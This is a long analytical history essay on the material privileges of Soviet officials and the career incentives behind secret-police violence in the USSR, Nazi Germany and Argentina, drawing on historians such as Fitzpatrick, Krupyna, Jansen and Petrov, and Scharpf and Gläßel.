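In the 1930s the main difficulty for most Soviet citizens was finding anything to buy. Fitzpatrick (1992), in *The Cultural Front*, quotes a worker in Iaroslavl who went looking for bread with his wife and children in July 1935. He queued for three hours and was getting out his money when the assistant told him there was none left. His wife set off at one o'clock and came home at five with two kilos of bread. At a tractor plant in Cheliabinsk that year, 72 percent of unmarried workers had bought their last pair of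 shoes on the black market.

Under these conditions, the right to use a particular shop could be worth more than a high salary. Suppose a coat cost 100 rubles in a restricted shop and 400 on the black market. An official earning 500 rubles a month could buy five with a month's pay, while someone earning 1,500 who had to use the black market could buy only three.

The state rationed food from 1929 to 1935 and again from 1941 to 1947. In the first period it also ran closed shops, which served only people attached to a particular office or workplace. By 1932 there were some 700 for engineers and managers alone. Closed shops usually charged less than other shops, and as a rule the most exclusive were the cheapest. One minor rural official, who had no proper footwear, asked to buy leather boots for 40 rubles at a shop for senior officials. The staff refused but let him buy rubber ones for 45.

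Osokina's *Our Daily Bread*, a history of Soviet distribution before the war, has a chapter called "The hierarchy of poverty". The phrase fits, because the luxuries in the closed shops included eggs, sausage and soap. Osokina also describes rationing as the carrot and the stick of the industrialization drive. A closed shop could keep an engineer at a remote building site, but it is hard to say how much of that was reward, because an extra ration works much like a threat when the alternative is hunger.

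In the 1940s workers had a larger bread ration than officials, but officials did better in almost everything else. Kalinina (2011) reports in *Benefits and Privileges of the Party and State Nomenklatura of Western Siberia*, a Russian-language study of the late Stalin years, that top-category workers were entitled to 800 grams of bread a day and office employees to 400 to 500. But workers in leading industries were entitled to only about two kilos of meat and fish a month, while a middle-ranking regional official got 5.5 kilos on top of his ordinary ration card. Supplies often failed, and officials then had to accept egg powder instead of meat. For the anniversary of the revolution in 1945, the Novosibirsk authorities set aside 85 kilos of caviar for 85 local leaders.

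The most senior officials also had books that entitled them to buy up to 1,000 rubles' worth of scarce manufactured goods every six months. Rural officials paid two and a half to three times as much for such goods as their urban colleagues, and some took things they were not entitled to. In one district of the Altai region, party secretaries took two rams from a collective farm for a banquet without paying, and they and their colleagues shared out imported goods meant for disabled veterans. The official norms therefore understate what some officials got.

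### Salaries, flats and dachas

A rule called the party maximum had limited what Communists could earn. World Socialist Movement's *The Soviet opposition* dates its abolition to 8 February 1932. From that March, the heads of industrial trusts could still earn no more than 600 rubles a month, according to a decree translated on the blog Neodemocracy (2020). But by October 1938 a regional party secretary earned 2,000 rubles, and some officials held several jobs and drew full pay for each.

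Officials also acquired their own hospitals and free rest homes. In 1928 builders began work on Government House, across the river from the Kremlin. Its 506 furnished flats had telephones and constant hot water. Most Muscovites shared a kitchen with other families, and so did many officials, because there were far too few such flats. Senior officials had chauffeurs, and the make of car depended on their rank. At one holiday resort for officials' families, the children looked down on a boy whose father had only a Ford.

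Dachas, or country houses, caused the most trouble. In 1938 the Politburo complained that disgraced leaders had built themselves palaces of 15 to 20 rooms. A newspaper in Kazan accused the city's former leaders of wasting 225,000 rubles of public money on dachas where they entertained their friends. The dachas did exist, but these accusations came out during the purge, when journalists had strong reasons to exaggerate.

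### The envelopes

By 1947 the state could no longer supply its officials reliably. In the Rovno region of western Ukraine, the year's allocation for officials' goods barely covered 12 leaders, and nearly 30 other senior officials got nothing. Rationing ended in December 1947. On 23 December Moscow told the republics to open the special shops to everyone, stop giving officials free food and pay them a "temporary allowance" of two to three times their salary instead.

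The Ukrainian government and party adopted the change on 14 January 1948. The Center for Urban History's *Resolution on the replacement of rations with financial compensation, 1948* explains that they used a separate budget to hide the payments from the public. About 2,000 people in Ukraine received the money, including 22 drivers. The first secretary of the Novosibirsk region received an allowance of 8,000 rubles a month.

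Oleksandr Liashko, a former engineer, learned of the system when he became a secretary of the Donetsk regional party committee in 1954. In his memoirs, excerpted in *Oleksandr Liashko on the Financial Privileges and Material Situation*, he recalls signing for a first month's salary of 1,800 rubles and wondering how he would support his family, since the rent alone was about 400. Then the finance officer took out an envelope containing another 4,000 rubles, tax-free. Liashko also gives the figure for the first secretary's envelope in the table, and the other figures there come from Krupyna.

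| Mid-1950s | Rubles a month |
|---|---|
| Cleaner in a local government office | 225 |
| Average industrial wage | 807 |
| Director of a large Kharkiv factory, before bonuses | 3,000 |
| Liashko, salary only | 1,800 |
| Liashko, salary and envelope | 5,800 |
| Regional first secretary, envelope only | 7,000 |

The envelope raised Liashko's income from just over twice the average industrial wage to about seven times that wage. He still could not afford a Pobeda car, which cost about three months of his full income and 22 months of a worker's. Factory directors often received bonuses as large as their salaries, and Petro Shelest, who ran the Kyiv aviation plant, did buy a Pobeda. Party officials were therefore not the best paid people in the country, but they lived comfortably enough that many of their wives had no job. In four regional committees, only 36 of 95 recipients had a wife who worked.

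The government cut the larger allowances by 15 to 33 percent in 1952 and abolished them all in January 1957. It raised official salaries at the same time, and Krupyna calculates that officials kept 80 to 90 percent of their former income. Liashko remembered a larger loss, from 5,800 rubles to a taxable 4,000, but he seems to misdate the abolition by about two years, so his figures may not be exact.

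### What dismissal cost

Elena Bonner, whose mother and stepfather were senior Communists in the 1930s, remembered that each piece of furniture in their flat had a small numbered plate nailed to it. The state owned both the furniture and the flat. When the NKVD arrested an official, the family could lose its home, its rations and its place at the rest home within days.

By contrast, a Hamburg shopkeeper who had taken over a Jewish competitor's business could sell it or leave it to his children, and he did not have to do anything more for the regime to keep it. Both men had a stake in their regime's survival (lock-in), but the Soviet official also needed his superiors' continued approval. The estates Hitler gave his generals were more like the shopkeeper's business.

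How much the official stood to lose depended on how long he could expect to stay. If his benefits are worth *b* a year and his chance of losing the post in any year is *p*, he will on average keep it for about 1/*p* years, which makes the benefits worth

$$V = \frac{b}{p}$$

If benefits are worth 1 a year and the risk of losing the post is one in four, *V* is 4. If the risk falls to one in twenty, *V* is 20. A ruler who keeps purging his officials would therefore have to give them five times the benefits to make their posts equally attractive. Krupyna describes the envelopes partly as compensation for fear, and suggests that Khrushchev could reduce them because he had reduced the repression. The calculation is consistent with this but understates the effect, because in 1937 many of those who lost their posts also lost their lives.

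Officials could keep some benefits after leaving their jobs. Some dachas belonged to cooperatives, and their owners could sell them. Officials could also save cash, which may be one reason they wanted it so much. The Hoover Institution points out that party officials risked their careers to get extra money, which they would hardly have done if special access had made money unimportant.

### A new ruling class?

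Leon Trotsky, the revolutionary leader whom Stalin had exiled, argued in *The Revolution Betrayed* (1937) that officials had usurped the workers' power. He would not call them a class, because they owned no factories and could not leave their posts to their children. But he thought privileges lost half their value if parents could not pass them on, and he expected officials to want property eventually. He warned that the fall of the bureaucracy would bring back capitalism unless the workers retook power.

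Milovan Djilas, a Communist who helped govern Yugoslavia before he broke with the party, called Communist officials a class. In *The New Class* (1957) he argued that they collectively owned the nationalised economy, since they decided how to use it and took the benefits. Michael Voslensky, a Soviet historian who moved to the West in the 1970s, went further in *Nomenklatura* (English edition 1984). In his view, officials ran the country above all to secure their own power and the comforts that came with it.

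The history of the envelopes fits Djilas's theory only in part. Officials did get a large share of scarce goods, and hid it from everyone else. But Moscow introduced, cut and abolished the allowances within ten years, and the recipients had little say. A class of owners would normally have more control over its income. Nor does the theory explain why Stalin killed so many of the supposed owners in 1937.

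Other historians see the privileges mainly as a response to shortage. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *End of Rationing* calls rationing an improvised reaction to disastrous economic conditions, which the state dropped when conditions improved. There was not enough food in 1931 to feed everyone properly, and the government fed the people it thought it needed most. The American journalist Louis Fischer comforted himself with a similar argument in 1935, writing that once there were enough flats, having one would no longer be a privilege.

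Shortage explains why privilege took the form of special shops, but not why officials were always among their customers. Officials' privileges did not fade as supplies improved. When rationing ended in 1935, officials received new subsidies, and when it ended in 1947, they received the envelopes. According to Brewminate, a history website, many observers thought that closed outlets multiplied in the 1970s and were most numerous in Brezhnev's last years, though nobody has exact figures. In support of the shortage explanation, queues did not get much shorter in those years even though the shops had more to sell.

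The officials rarely seem to have felt like a ruling class. Fitzpatrick argues that they justified their comforts as a matter of culture, or *kul'turnost'*, which covered clean fingernails and good manners as well as books, and in the 1930s came to include nice furniture. Their reasoning was that, since Russia was still backward, the most cultured people should have these things first and everyone else later. One newspaper held up as a model a reporter called Avdeev, who spent a long time at a department store counter choosing teaspoons for his wife.

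The regime also gave prizes to Stakhanovites, who were ordinary workers and peasants who greatly exceeded their production targets. At a conference in the mid-1930s, the Politburo member Anastas Mikoyan asked one of them what her workmate did with her wages of 1,336 rubles a month. She replied that her workmate was buying ivory-coloured shoes, a crêpe de Chine dress and a coat, which together cost 1,080 rubles. Journalists reported such rewards in detail but kept quiet about what officials got. The publicity suggested that anybody could earn luxuries by working hard, and it gave other workers a reason to try.

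Fitzpatrick finds no sign that officials before the war saw themselves as traitors to the revolution. That is plausible, though it would have been dangerous for an official who felt that way to say so. If she is right, many accepted the privileges without giving up their beliefs, and some may have believed more firmly because the system treated them well.

### Resentment

In the 1930s police informers heard Muscovites complain that Communists lived like lords. The press took up these complaints during the Great Terror, alleging, for example, that the deputy director of a metallurgical plant in Makeevka had ordered a subordinate to call a doctor for his dog. An official's enemies could therefore use his comforts, such as a dacha, against him in the press.

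After Khrushchev's speech against Stalin in 1956, some party members openly criticized their leaders' way of life. At a closed meeting in a Kyiv language institute, Borys Shcherbyna complained that senior officials lived behind guards, paid no tax on the allowances they received in envelopes, and had servants although their wives did not work. Krupyna believes that such criticism helped to end these allowances the following year.

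Matthews (1978), *Privilege in the Soviet Union*, is the standard study of privilege in the 1970s. Because the authorities restricted publication of data on high incomes and discouraged even the word "elite", Matthews relied largely on legal documents and interviews with émigrés. According to Krupyna's summary, Matthews argued that privilege lasted because many Soviet citizens wanted to live better than their neighbours and thought that skilled people deserved more. The party had also never promised complete equality, and secrecy kept citizens from seeing how large the differences were.

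By the 1980s, differences in official pay were small. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Soviet Privileged Class Is Under Fire", written after the 1986 party congress, reported that Politburo members earned little more than skilled workers but had benefits that ordinary people could not hope to get. Delegates at the congress had publicly criticised the system of privilege. Such anger may have weakened the regime, but it doesn't show whether the privileges had made officials more loyal.

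### Did the privileges make officials loyal?

According to Liashko, Khrushchev told the Central Committee that Stalin had used the envelopes to bribe senior officials, "so they would know from whose hands they were being fed". Khrushchev was well placed to know, since he had signed the Ukrainian resolution of 1948 himself, but he also had a motive for blaming Stalin. Kalinina likewise concludes that the leadership was buying loyalty and strengthening its control by dividing officials from one another. She infers this from how the payments were distributed, which is good evidence of what the leaders intended but weak evidence of what the officials did in return.

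Liashko's case counts against the idea that the money recruited people. He had left a factory job that paid nearly twice his later party salary, and he says he had heard only rumours of the envelopes when he moved to Donetsk. Secret payments can't attract people who don't know about them, although they may persuade officials to stay. But Liashko was writing his memoirs in old age and had reason not to say that he took party work for the money.

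News of the secret allowance had leaked in Kharkiv by 1948. Deputy heads of department in the regional party committee earned 1,400 rubles a month, while their superiors received 3,100 more for what the deputies considered much the same work. A group of deputies and instructors complained to Moscow of a "great injustice" and said it was affecting their performance. Their complaint complicates the argument that the allowance secured loyalty, because it may have made 2,000 people in Ukraine more reliable but it annoyed the people just below them. But the complainants wanted the allowance too, and the hope of tripling their income by promotion gave them a strong reason to behave.

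The abolition of the envelopes is a rough version of the withdrawal test. In June 1957, five months after the decision, most of the party's top leaders tried to remove Khrushchev. The Central Committee, which included many regional secretaries who had just lost their allowances, voted to keep him. The loss had evidently not turned them against him, but higher salaries had made up for most of it, and Khrushchev had recently given the regions more power. When his colleagues tried again in 1964, the Central Committee let them remove him. By then he had limited how long officials could stay in office and split the regional party committees in two. Officials seem to have minded threats to their posts much more than losing the envelopes, which makes sense if nearly everything else they had depended on those posts.

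Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced him, left most officials where they were. Krupyna describes a period of predictable appointments, greater comfort and tolerance of misconduct. Job security gave officials more to lose than under Stalin, because it made their posts worth more, but they were also much less likely to lose them. If the party hardly ever dismissed anyone, even for corruption, officials had little reason to be careful.

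### Taking the assets

In *Stealing the State* (1998), the American political scientist Steven Solnick argued that the Soviet Union fell apart largely because its officials stopped obeying and took the assets they managed. He studied the Komsomol, the system that assigned graduates to jobs, and military conscription. Supervision had been weak in all three even before Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, because superiors relied on subordinates for information. The reforms gave local officials more freedom, and those in the Komsomol began to put its money and buildings into businesses they controlled.

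Solnick compared the result to a bank run. Depositors who trust a bank leave their money there, but once others start to withdraw, they have to hurry or get nothing. Similarly, an official who saw colleagues taking assets without punishment could conclude that the centre was losing control and that there would soon be nothing left to take.

The value of a post, *V*, helps to show why this could happen so quickly. Suppose an official can take an asset worth *A*, with a chance *q* that his superiors catch him and he loses both the asset and his post. If they don't, he keeps both. Taking it pays when (1 − *q*)(*A* + *V*) is greater than *V*, or

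$$A > \frac{q}{1-q}\,V$$

An official with a secure post worth 20 and an even chance of getting caught would steal only an asset worth more than 20. If the chance of getting caught drops to one in ten, he would steal anything worth more than about 2.2. If he also expects the system to collapse soon, so that his post is worth only 2, the threshold falls to roughly 0.2. Each unpunished theft makes the next official less afraid of getting caught and less confident that his post will last.

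Officials did not own their privileges, which had helped the state control them but now worked against it. An official would lose his chauffeur and his place at the sanatorium under a new political order, but he could keep a building or a bank account. Had he already owned his dacha and his factory, he might have had more reason to defend the government that protected them, or at least less reason to rush to acquire property.

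Solnick's account explains the speed of the collapse better than its beginning, because officials could take assets openly only after Gorbachev had weakened the controls on them. National movements in the republics and a failing economy also did great damage, and neither resulted from officials' greed. Some of the most privileged people in the country tried to save the Soviet state. The leaders of the failed coup of August 1991 included the prime minister, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the secret police. They may have been protecting their posts or may have believed in the Soviet Union, but most officials below them waited to see who would win.

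## Career pressure in the secret police and the army

Officials with chauffeurs and dachas had privileges to protect. The political scientists Christian Gläßel and Adam Scharpf have instead studied army officers whose careers had stalled, and argue that dictators find many of their torturers among these men. They call the motive career pressure, meaning that the prospect of stalled promotion or forced exit makes risky or brutal service attractive to an official.

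### Why a weak officer might volunteer

An army has many lieutenants and few generals, so at every rank more officers want promotion than can get it. Many armies also have an "up or out" rule that forces officers to retire if they repeatedly miss promotion. Scharpf and Gläßel (2020) argue in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* that academy marks matter a great deal for promotion, because good marks lead to advanced training, which leads to senior posts. An officer who graduated near the bottom can expect to leave at a middling rank with few skills that civilian employers want.

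Secret police work offers a weak officer a chance to save his career because better officers avoid it. The work involves spying on fellow citizens, torturing and sometimes killing them, and it is hard on the officers too. Brazilian secret police officers suffered from insomnia, high blood pressure and depression, made worse because they couldn't talk about their work. A weak officer therefore has fewer strong rivals there than in the regular army. He can also show the regime that he will do what others won't, which is hard to show by training conscripts.

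Suppose promotion to colonel is worth V to an officer. His chance of getting it is a if he stays in the regular army and s if he serves in the secret police, and the work costs him C. Leaving belief and fear aside, he volunteers when

$$V(s-a) \geq C$$

Suppose the value of promotion, V, is 20 and the burden of secret police service, C, is 6. An officer with top marks has a 70 percent chance of promotion without the service and 80 percent with it, so he gains only 2 by volunteering, which is less than the burden. A weak officer whose chance rises from 10 to 50 percent gains 8, so he volunteers. The offer is a reward even if he is under threat of discharge, because he faced that threat before anyone offered him the work and refusing would not make it worse.

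A dictator has reasons to accept weak officers. An able security chief might use his talents to seize power, or sit out a crisis because he expects any new ruler to need him. An officer who owes his rank to the secret police has fewer alternatives. Scharpf and Gläßel add that an officer's immediate superiors, often weak officers themselves, prefer subordinates who won't be promoted past them.

Their book *Making a Career in Dictatorship*, published in February 2026, adds another option for officers whose careers have stalled. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Banal but brutal* (2026), such an officer can take a "detour" through a repressive unit to prove his worth to the present ruler, or try "forcing", which means joining a coup in the hope of a better post under the next ruler. The Hertie School's *Making a career in dictatorship* (2026) explains how a ruler can encourage the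 detour by creating a "second ladder", a well-funded institution that is easy to enter and answers to hardly anyone. People who can't rise elsewhere can rise there, and they learn that nobody will punish them for misconduct.

Scharpf told University Post, in *What do PhD students and ICE agents have in common?*, that officers under career pressure may turn to a coup if no leader offers them promotion. This makes the theory harder to test. If brutal loyalty and treason both count as effects of career pressure, almost any extreme act by a disappointed officer will seem to confirm the theory, so the link to career pressure needs separate evidence in each case.

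### The records of 4,287 Argentine officers

The best evidence on the secret police comes from Argentina's military dictatorship of 1976 to 1983, which was not totalitarian. Generals led by Jorge Videla overthrew President Isabel Perón and ruled through the armed forces. They believed that a Soviet-backed enemy was hiding throughout society, but they had no mass party like the Nazis or the Soviet Communists and did not try to remake society as a whole. Their officers' conduct is evidence about armies with regular promotion systems, and it applies to the SS or the NKVD only by analogy.

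The Argentine junta's most powerful secret police unit was Intelligence Battalion 601. Its men spied on people, kidnapped them and took them to secret prisons, where most were tortured and eventually killed. In 2015 the justice ministry published information on who had worked there. Scharpf and Gläßel linked it to the career records of all 4,287 officers who graduated from the army academy between 1947 and 1975. Of these, 152 had served in the battalion.

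They measured early performance by each officer's place in his graduating class, on a scale from 0 for the best to 100 for the worst:

$$\text{graduation rank} = \frac{\text{place}-1}{\text{class size}-1}\times 100$$

A cadet who came 31st out of 121 scores 25. The academy ranked the officers before they joined the battalion, so serving in the battalion can't have affected their ranks.

A typical infantry officer from the bottom of his class had a 9 percent chance of serving in the battalion, 3.6 times the 2.5 percent chance of one from the top (reported in the article as a 360 percent increase, but actually 260 percent). The margins of error, 5 to 14 percent and 2 to 4 percent, do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Still, 91 percent of officers at the very bottom never served in the battalion. Although it was too small to take them all, the figure is a reason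 not to assume that poor marks turned officers into torturers.

Other parts of the records fit the theory. Officers with poor marks were less likely to get advanced training and more likely to retire early. When the battalion was new, its commanders tended to put the weaker arrivals in the department that did the kidnapping and killing. Marks mattered greatly for promotion in the rest of the army but made no clear difference inside the battalion.

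Scharpf and Gläßel tested whether service in the battalion helped officers' careers by comparing its members with other officers of similar age and marks. Members stayed in the army 16 months longer on average and retired at higher ranks. This is a modest gain in careers of more than 25 years, but it probably understates what the men had hoped for, because several faced discharge after the junta fell. Some of the gain may also be a selection effect, since men determined enough to volunteer for such work might have stayed in the army longer anyway.

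A more serious gap is that the records show who served in the battalion but not who asked to. Officers could state each year where they wanted to serve, but the general staff decided. If the staff had sent the battalion the men whom other units didn't want, the link between poor marks and service in the battalion would look much the same. The members' later promotions are weak evidence against this, since armies rarely promote people they are trying to get rid of. Lists of the officers' stated preferences, if any survive, would be a much better test.

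The study also offers some evidence that ideology mattered. Officers who had trained entirely under earlier military governments, which taught cadets how to fight revolutionaries, had about twice the odds of serving in the battalion as officers who had done none of their training under those governments. Infantry officers, who were mostly nationalists from modest backgrounds, had odds about two thirds higher than officers outside the infantry and cavalry. The infantry officers' higher odds could reflect class as much as conviction, but neither difference has much to do with officers' marks.

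### A singer and a pastor in the killing units

Historians have no comparable set of records for Nazi Germany, so Gläßel and Scharpf studied individual lives instead. DW's *Hitler's henchmen killed for promotions and recognition* (2026) describes two of them. Waldemar Klingelhöfer was an opera singer who left the state theatre in Kassel in 1935 to run the cultural department of the SD. In 1941 he joined one of the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile units that murdered Jews in eastern Europe. He spoke Russian and said he had gone as a translator, but he came to lead a detachment, ordered executions and carried some out himself.

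Ernst Biberstein was one of the first Protestant pastors in the Nazi Party. He worked at the ministry for church affairs while spying for the SD, and when the ministry grew dissatisfied with him, he made his career in the SD and the SS. In 1942 he took command of a killing unit in Kyiv and ordered the murder of thousands of people.

Gläßel attributes Klingelhöfer's conduct to "plain career pressure". He and Scharpf contrast this explanation with Daniel Goldhagen's *Hitler's Willing Executioners*, which traced the murders to antisemitism. They argue that most such men were newcomers with little or no police experience, and so had more to prove. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, and Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the SD, encouraged this. Himmler wanted to thin out the ranks from time to time so the remaining men would work harder, knowing their promotion was "by no means guaranteed". Heydrich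 called service in the Einsatzgruppen a chance to prove oneself and earn a distinction.

Biberstein fits the theory fairly well, since his first career had stalled. Klingelhöfer fits it less well, because he left a comfortable office job and nothing in DW's account suggests that he was failing at it. Newcomers were also not necessarily underachievers. The leaders of the Einsatzgruppen included lawyers and professors, and SS members were on the whole better educated than other party members. Scharpf points out that the Weimar Republic had more graduates than suitable jobs, so able people could get stuck too. That is plausible, but it extends the idea of career pressure to much of an educated generation, most of whom never commanded a killing unit.

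Evidence of ideological belief is also easy to find in both men's lives. Klingelhöfer joined an antisemitic association in 1920, before the SS existed, so he could not have been seeking an SS career. He also published a book about the supposed influence of Jews and Freemasons in Russia before joining the SD. Himmler and Heydrich personally chose both men, and would hardly have done so without some confidence in their politics.

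Gläßel and Scharpf's book also has a case study of Stalin's Soviet Union. Their earlier article cited the historian Paul Gregory, who found that many NKVD men were poorly educated and less capable than other Soviet officials. This is what one would expect of a second career ladder, but not everyone joined the NKVD by choice. Vasily Riasnoi, a regional party secretary, recalled that the party summoned him to Moscow in February 1937, where he was one of a group of party officials being transferred to the NKVD.

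### Quotas and promotions in the NKVD

On 30 July 1937, Yezhov, the head of the NKVD, issued order No. 00447, which set regional quotas for that year's mass operation. Each region had one quota for executions and another for sentences to camps or prisons. A troika, usually the regional NKVD chief, the party secretary and the prosecutor, passed the sentences. Regional NKVD chiefs could ask Moscow for higher quotas.

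The quotas grew out of figures the regions had supplied. Jansen and Petrov (2002), in *Stalin's Loyal Executioner*, a biography of Yezhov, report that Nikita Khrushchev, then Moscow's party chief, had registered 8,500 people for execution and 32,805 for the camps. Yezhov's *Operational Order* (1937) set Moscow's quotas at 5,000 and 30,000, so the centre at first allowed fewer executions than Khrushchev had registered. It then let the totals rise far beyond the original plan.

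| Order No. 00447 | Original quota | Sentenced by November 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 75,950 | 386,798 |
| Other sentences, mainly camp | 193,000 | 380,599 |

Regional party and NKVD officials kept asking for higher arrest quotas, according to The Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov's initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937*. Bukovsky Archive's *31 january 1938 pb 5748* (2017) records that on 31 January 1938 the Politburo approved another 57,200 victims and told the regions without a new quota to finish by 15 February. Within days, the party secretary in Gorky wrote to Moscow about a deadline of 20 March. The dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, quoted in Bukovsky Archive's *Great Terror in Gorky Region* (2016), compared such requests to reports on grain and milk. Officials who had met their target asked permission to "over-fulfil" the plan to show their zeal.

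The initiative remained under Moscow's control. *Regional influences on the formulation and implementation of NKVD Order 00447* (2010), an article in Europe-Asia Studies, calls the regions' role "significant, but subordinate". Jansen and Petrov likewise found that most regions kept to the quotas Moscow had approved, and that Moscow constantly encouraged them to ask for more. Yezhov told the new NKVD chief in Smolensk that he could have any quota he needed.

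Unlike the Dutch bounty hunters, NKVD officers received no premium for each arrest, but they could hope for honours. On 27 July 1937, three days before the order, Yezhov and about 120 of his officers received medals at a ceremony. That December, according to Jansen and Petrov, nearly a hundred NKVD men won seats in the Soviet parliament in elections that offered no choice of candidate. The medals showed everyone in the service how highly the leadership valued this kind of work, though they can't have been a reward for operations that had not yet begun.

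Officers could also find competition rewarding in itself. When officers in Western Siberia learned that their province had come second in the country for destroying enemies, the mood "reached ecstasy", according to one of them. This reaction is hard to explain by promotion prospects alone, since most of them could not have expected to be promoted.

Omsk, in Siberia, had three NKVD chiefs in 1937. Eduard Salyn lost the post on 23 July, and the NKVD arrested him in August and shot him a year later. Gorbach succeeded him, and Konstantin Valukhin soon replaced Gorbach. Omsk's original quota for executions was 1,000, but by 10 December its troika had sentenced 11,050 people to death, 50 more than its enlarged quota. Valukhin wrote to Yezhov to ask him to approve the extra 50. In April 1938 Valukhin became party chief in Sverdlovsk. The next month the NKVD chief in Kirov became party chief in Krasnodar.

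Valukhin was promoted after a great many killings, but this doesn't prove that he was promoted because of their number. Jansen and Petrov describe such appointments as part of Yezhov's effort to put his own people in important posts, so loyalty to him may have counted for more. In July 1937 Yezhov reportedly criticised two other regional chiefs as too slow, yet both were promoted to NKVD headquarters that autumn. Comparing chiefs' later careers with the number of people they had sentenced, region by region, would show whether the totals made any difference.

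### The fear of seeming slack

A colleague heard that Salyn had protested against the quotas at a conference in Moscow in July 1937 and that Yezhov had him arrested on the spot. But according to the archives, the arrest came weeks later. Two days before his dismissal, Salyn had telegraphed his deputy in Omsk to prepare for arrests on 28 July, so he may have objected to the quotas and still intended to fill them.

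Two chiefs who attended the conference described it differently. Sergei Mironov of Western Siberia testified that Yezhov had threatened those who showed "operational inertness", that several arrests followed, and that the others went home depressed. Alexander Uspensky of Orenburg said the chiefs had tried to outdo one another with enormous figures. Both men gave this evidence as prisoners in 1939. Mironov had an obvious reason to say he had acted under threat, and Uspensky's interrogators by then wanted evidence of the NKVD's excesses.

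Both accounts are probably true in part. The NKVD arrested at least four regional chiefs that July, so the threat was real. But Mironov seems to have done more than the minimum after he got home. He told his officers that they need not stop at the quota of 10,800 for the first category, those to be shot, and could arrest 20,000 people if necessary and sort them out afterwards.

Fear can explain this zeal if the chiefs thought Moscow was comparing them with one another. If Moscow punished only those who missed a fixed quota of 1,000, a frightened chief would stop at 1,000. But if it punished whichever of three chiefs had the lowest figure, a chief with 1,000 would be in danger as soon as the other two reached 1,100. If he then went to 1,200, they would have to follow, and no figure would be safe. An ambitious chief who wanted the highest figure would behave the same way, so requests for higher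 quotas aren't evidence for one motive over the other.

The NKVD also ran operations against Poles, Germans and other nationalities without quotas, so regional chiefs could arrest as many people as they liked. These operations led to more than 335,000 sentences, nearly three quarters of them death sentences. The chiefs were therefore not just trying to meet quotas, although Yezhov pressed them to hurry and Stalin praised the results.

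Officials could also get into trouble for too much zeal. In early 1937 the party leadership criticised Pavel Postyshev, a senior party official in Ukraine, for publicly doubting accusations against people he knew, then moved him to Kuibyshev on the Volga. There he disbanded thirty district party committees in three months and called their leaders enemies of the people. Yezhov and others attacked him for this at a party meeting in January 1938, and the NKVD arrested him the next month. At the same meeting Georgy Malenkov, who ran the party's personnel department, said that some Communists were repressing others to protect themselves, and called them careerists. The charge was convenient for the leadership, but Postyshev's change of behaviour suggests that some officials did act this way.

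In November 1938 Stalin ended the mass operations and blamed the NKVD for their excesses, while maintaining that the purge itself had been necessary. Lavrenty Beria replaced Yezhov and arrested many of his officers. Jansen and Petrov describe an NKVD chief in Crimea who failed to notice the change in time. Over two days at the end of November his men shot 770 people, and he took part in shooting 553 of them. Beria's NKVD arrested him for continuing the shootings after the troikas had been dissolved.

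Jansen and Petrov name ten of the officers, besides Yezhov, who received medals in July 1937. By the end of April 1939, at least seven of the ten had been arrested or had killed themselves. These ten were among the most prominent officers, so they were probably in more danger than the rest. They had good reason to expect danger, since Yezhov had risen by purging the men of his predecessor, Genrikh Yagoda. In Argentina, career pressure meant early retirement, but a failed NKVD chief could expect to be shot. The promotions may have made the work more attractive, but they probably did no more than that.

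### Competing without orders

Moscow gave NKVD chiefs numbers to compete over, but the economists Breton and Wintrobe (1986) argued in *The Bureaucracy of Murder Revisited* that Nazi officials competed even when nobody had told them exactly what to do. They were answering many Nazis' defence that a subordinate merely carries out orders. *The bureaucracy of murder* (2004), a later article with supporting evidence, summarises their model as one in which superiors trade with their subordinates over time and let offices compete. The subordinates provide "informal services", such as an initiative that no order required, in return for "informal payments", such as faster promotion or a bigger office.

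Suppose two officials know that their superior wants the Jews driven out of a city. He gives no order, but he will promote whichever of them proposes the harsher plan. If the plans are equally harsh, or if neither man proposes anything, each has an even chance. The promotion is worth 12 to either man. The effort and moral discomfort of proposing a plan lower his payoff by 2 if the plan is moderate and by 5 if it is radical. The table shows the first official's expected payoff.

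| First official's choice | Rival does nothing | Rival is moderate | Rival is radical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate plan | 10 | 4 | −2 |
| Radical plan | 7 | 7 | 1 |

If the rival does nothing, the first official does best with a moderate plan. If the rival chooses a moderate or radical plan, the first official does best with a radical one. The rival reasons in the same way, so the superior gets radical plans from both by offering one promotion, without giving an order. Each official has an expected gain of 1, compared with 6 if both had done nothing.

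The superior can't put the bargain in writing, so it depends on trust. If each official thought the superior had only a two-in-three chance of keeping his word, the promotion would be worth 8 instead of 12. Two radical plans would then leave each official with 4 − 5 = −1, and either would do better to drop out. An official who hated Jews might still compete, because the radical plan would trouble his conscience less or even please him.

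This model explains well how vague wishes at the top could produce detailed plans lower down, but it explains less well why those plans were murderous. Officials who compete for a superior's favour will do whatever they think he wants, and in another ministry they might have competed to build canals. These officials learned what Hitler and Himmler wanted from Nazi doctrine, so the model works only if the leaders believed in that doctrine, even if everyone below them was a careerist.

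### Eichmann's motives

Adolf Eichmann, whose case Breton and Wintrobe discussed, ran the Gestapo office that organised the deportation of Jews from much of Europe. In Vienna in 1938 he had set up a central office that forced Jews to emigrate and stripped them of their property as they left. The Amsterdam office that later employed the Dutch bounty hunters followed the Vienna office's example. Eichmann rose from second lieutenant to lieutenant colonel in the SS in four years. Israeli agents captured him in Argentina in 1960, and Israel tried him in Jerusalem and hanged him in 1962.

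The philosopher Hannah Arendt reported on Adolf Eichmann's trial in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), the book that made "the banality of evil" famous. She thought Eichmann had no motives beyond "an extraordinary diligence in looking out for his personal advancement". In a 1964 conversation quoted by DW, she called him a typical bureaucrat who was not particularly hungry for power, and she doubted that ideology had played a very large role.

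The historian David Cesarani disagreed in his biography *Eichmann* (2004). In his account, Eichmann was ambitious but not yet a fanatic when he joined the SD as a young man. He learned there to see Jews as a dangerous enemy, and became a willing organiser of genocide. Bettina Stangneth, in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), studied what Eichmann wrote and said while hiding in Argentina. In 1957 he told a circle of Nazi sympathisers there that he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews they had counted in Europe. Stangneth concluded that the dull clerk in the Jerusalem courtroom was a role Eichmann had prepared.

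Adolf Eichmann had something to gain from both accounts he gave of himself. In Jerusalem he was on trial for his life and had good reason to present himself as a man who only processed papers. In Argentina he was talking to people who admired the SS, and may have made himself sound more fanatical and more important than he had been. But the Argentine statements are harder to explain away, because he was in hiding and they could only endanger him, and the SS no longer existed to promote him.

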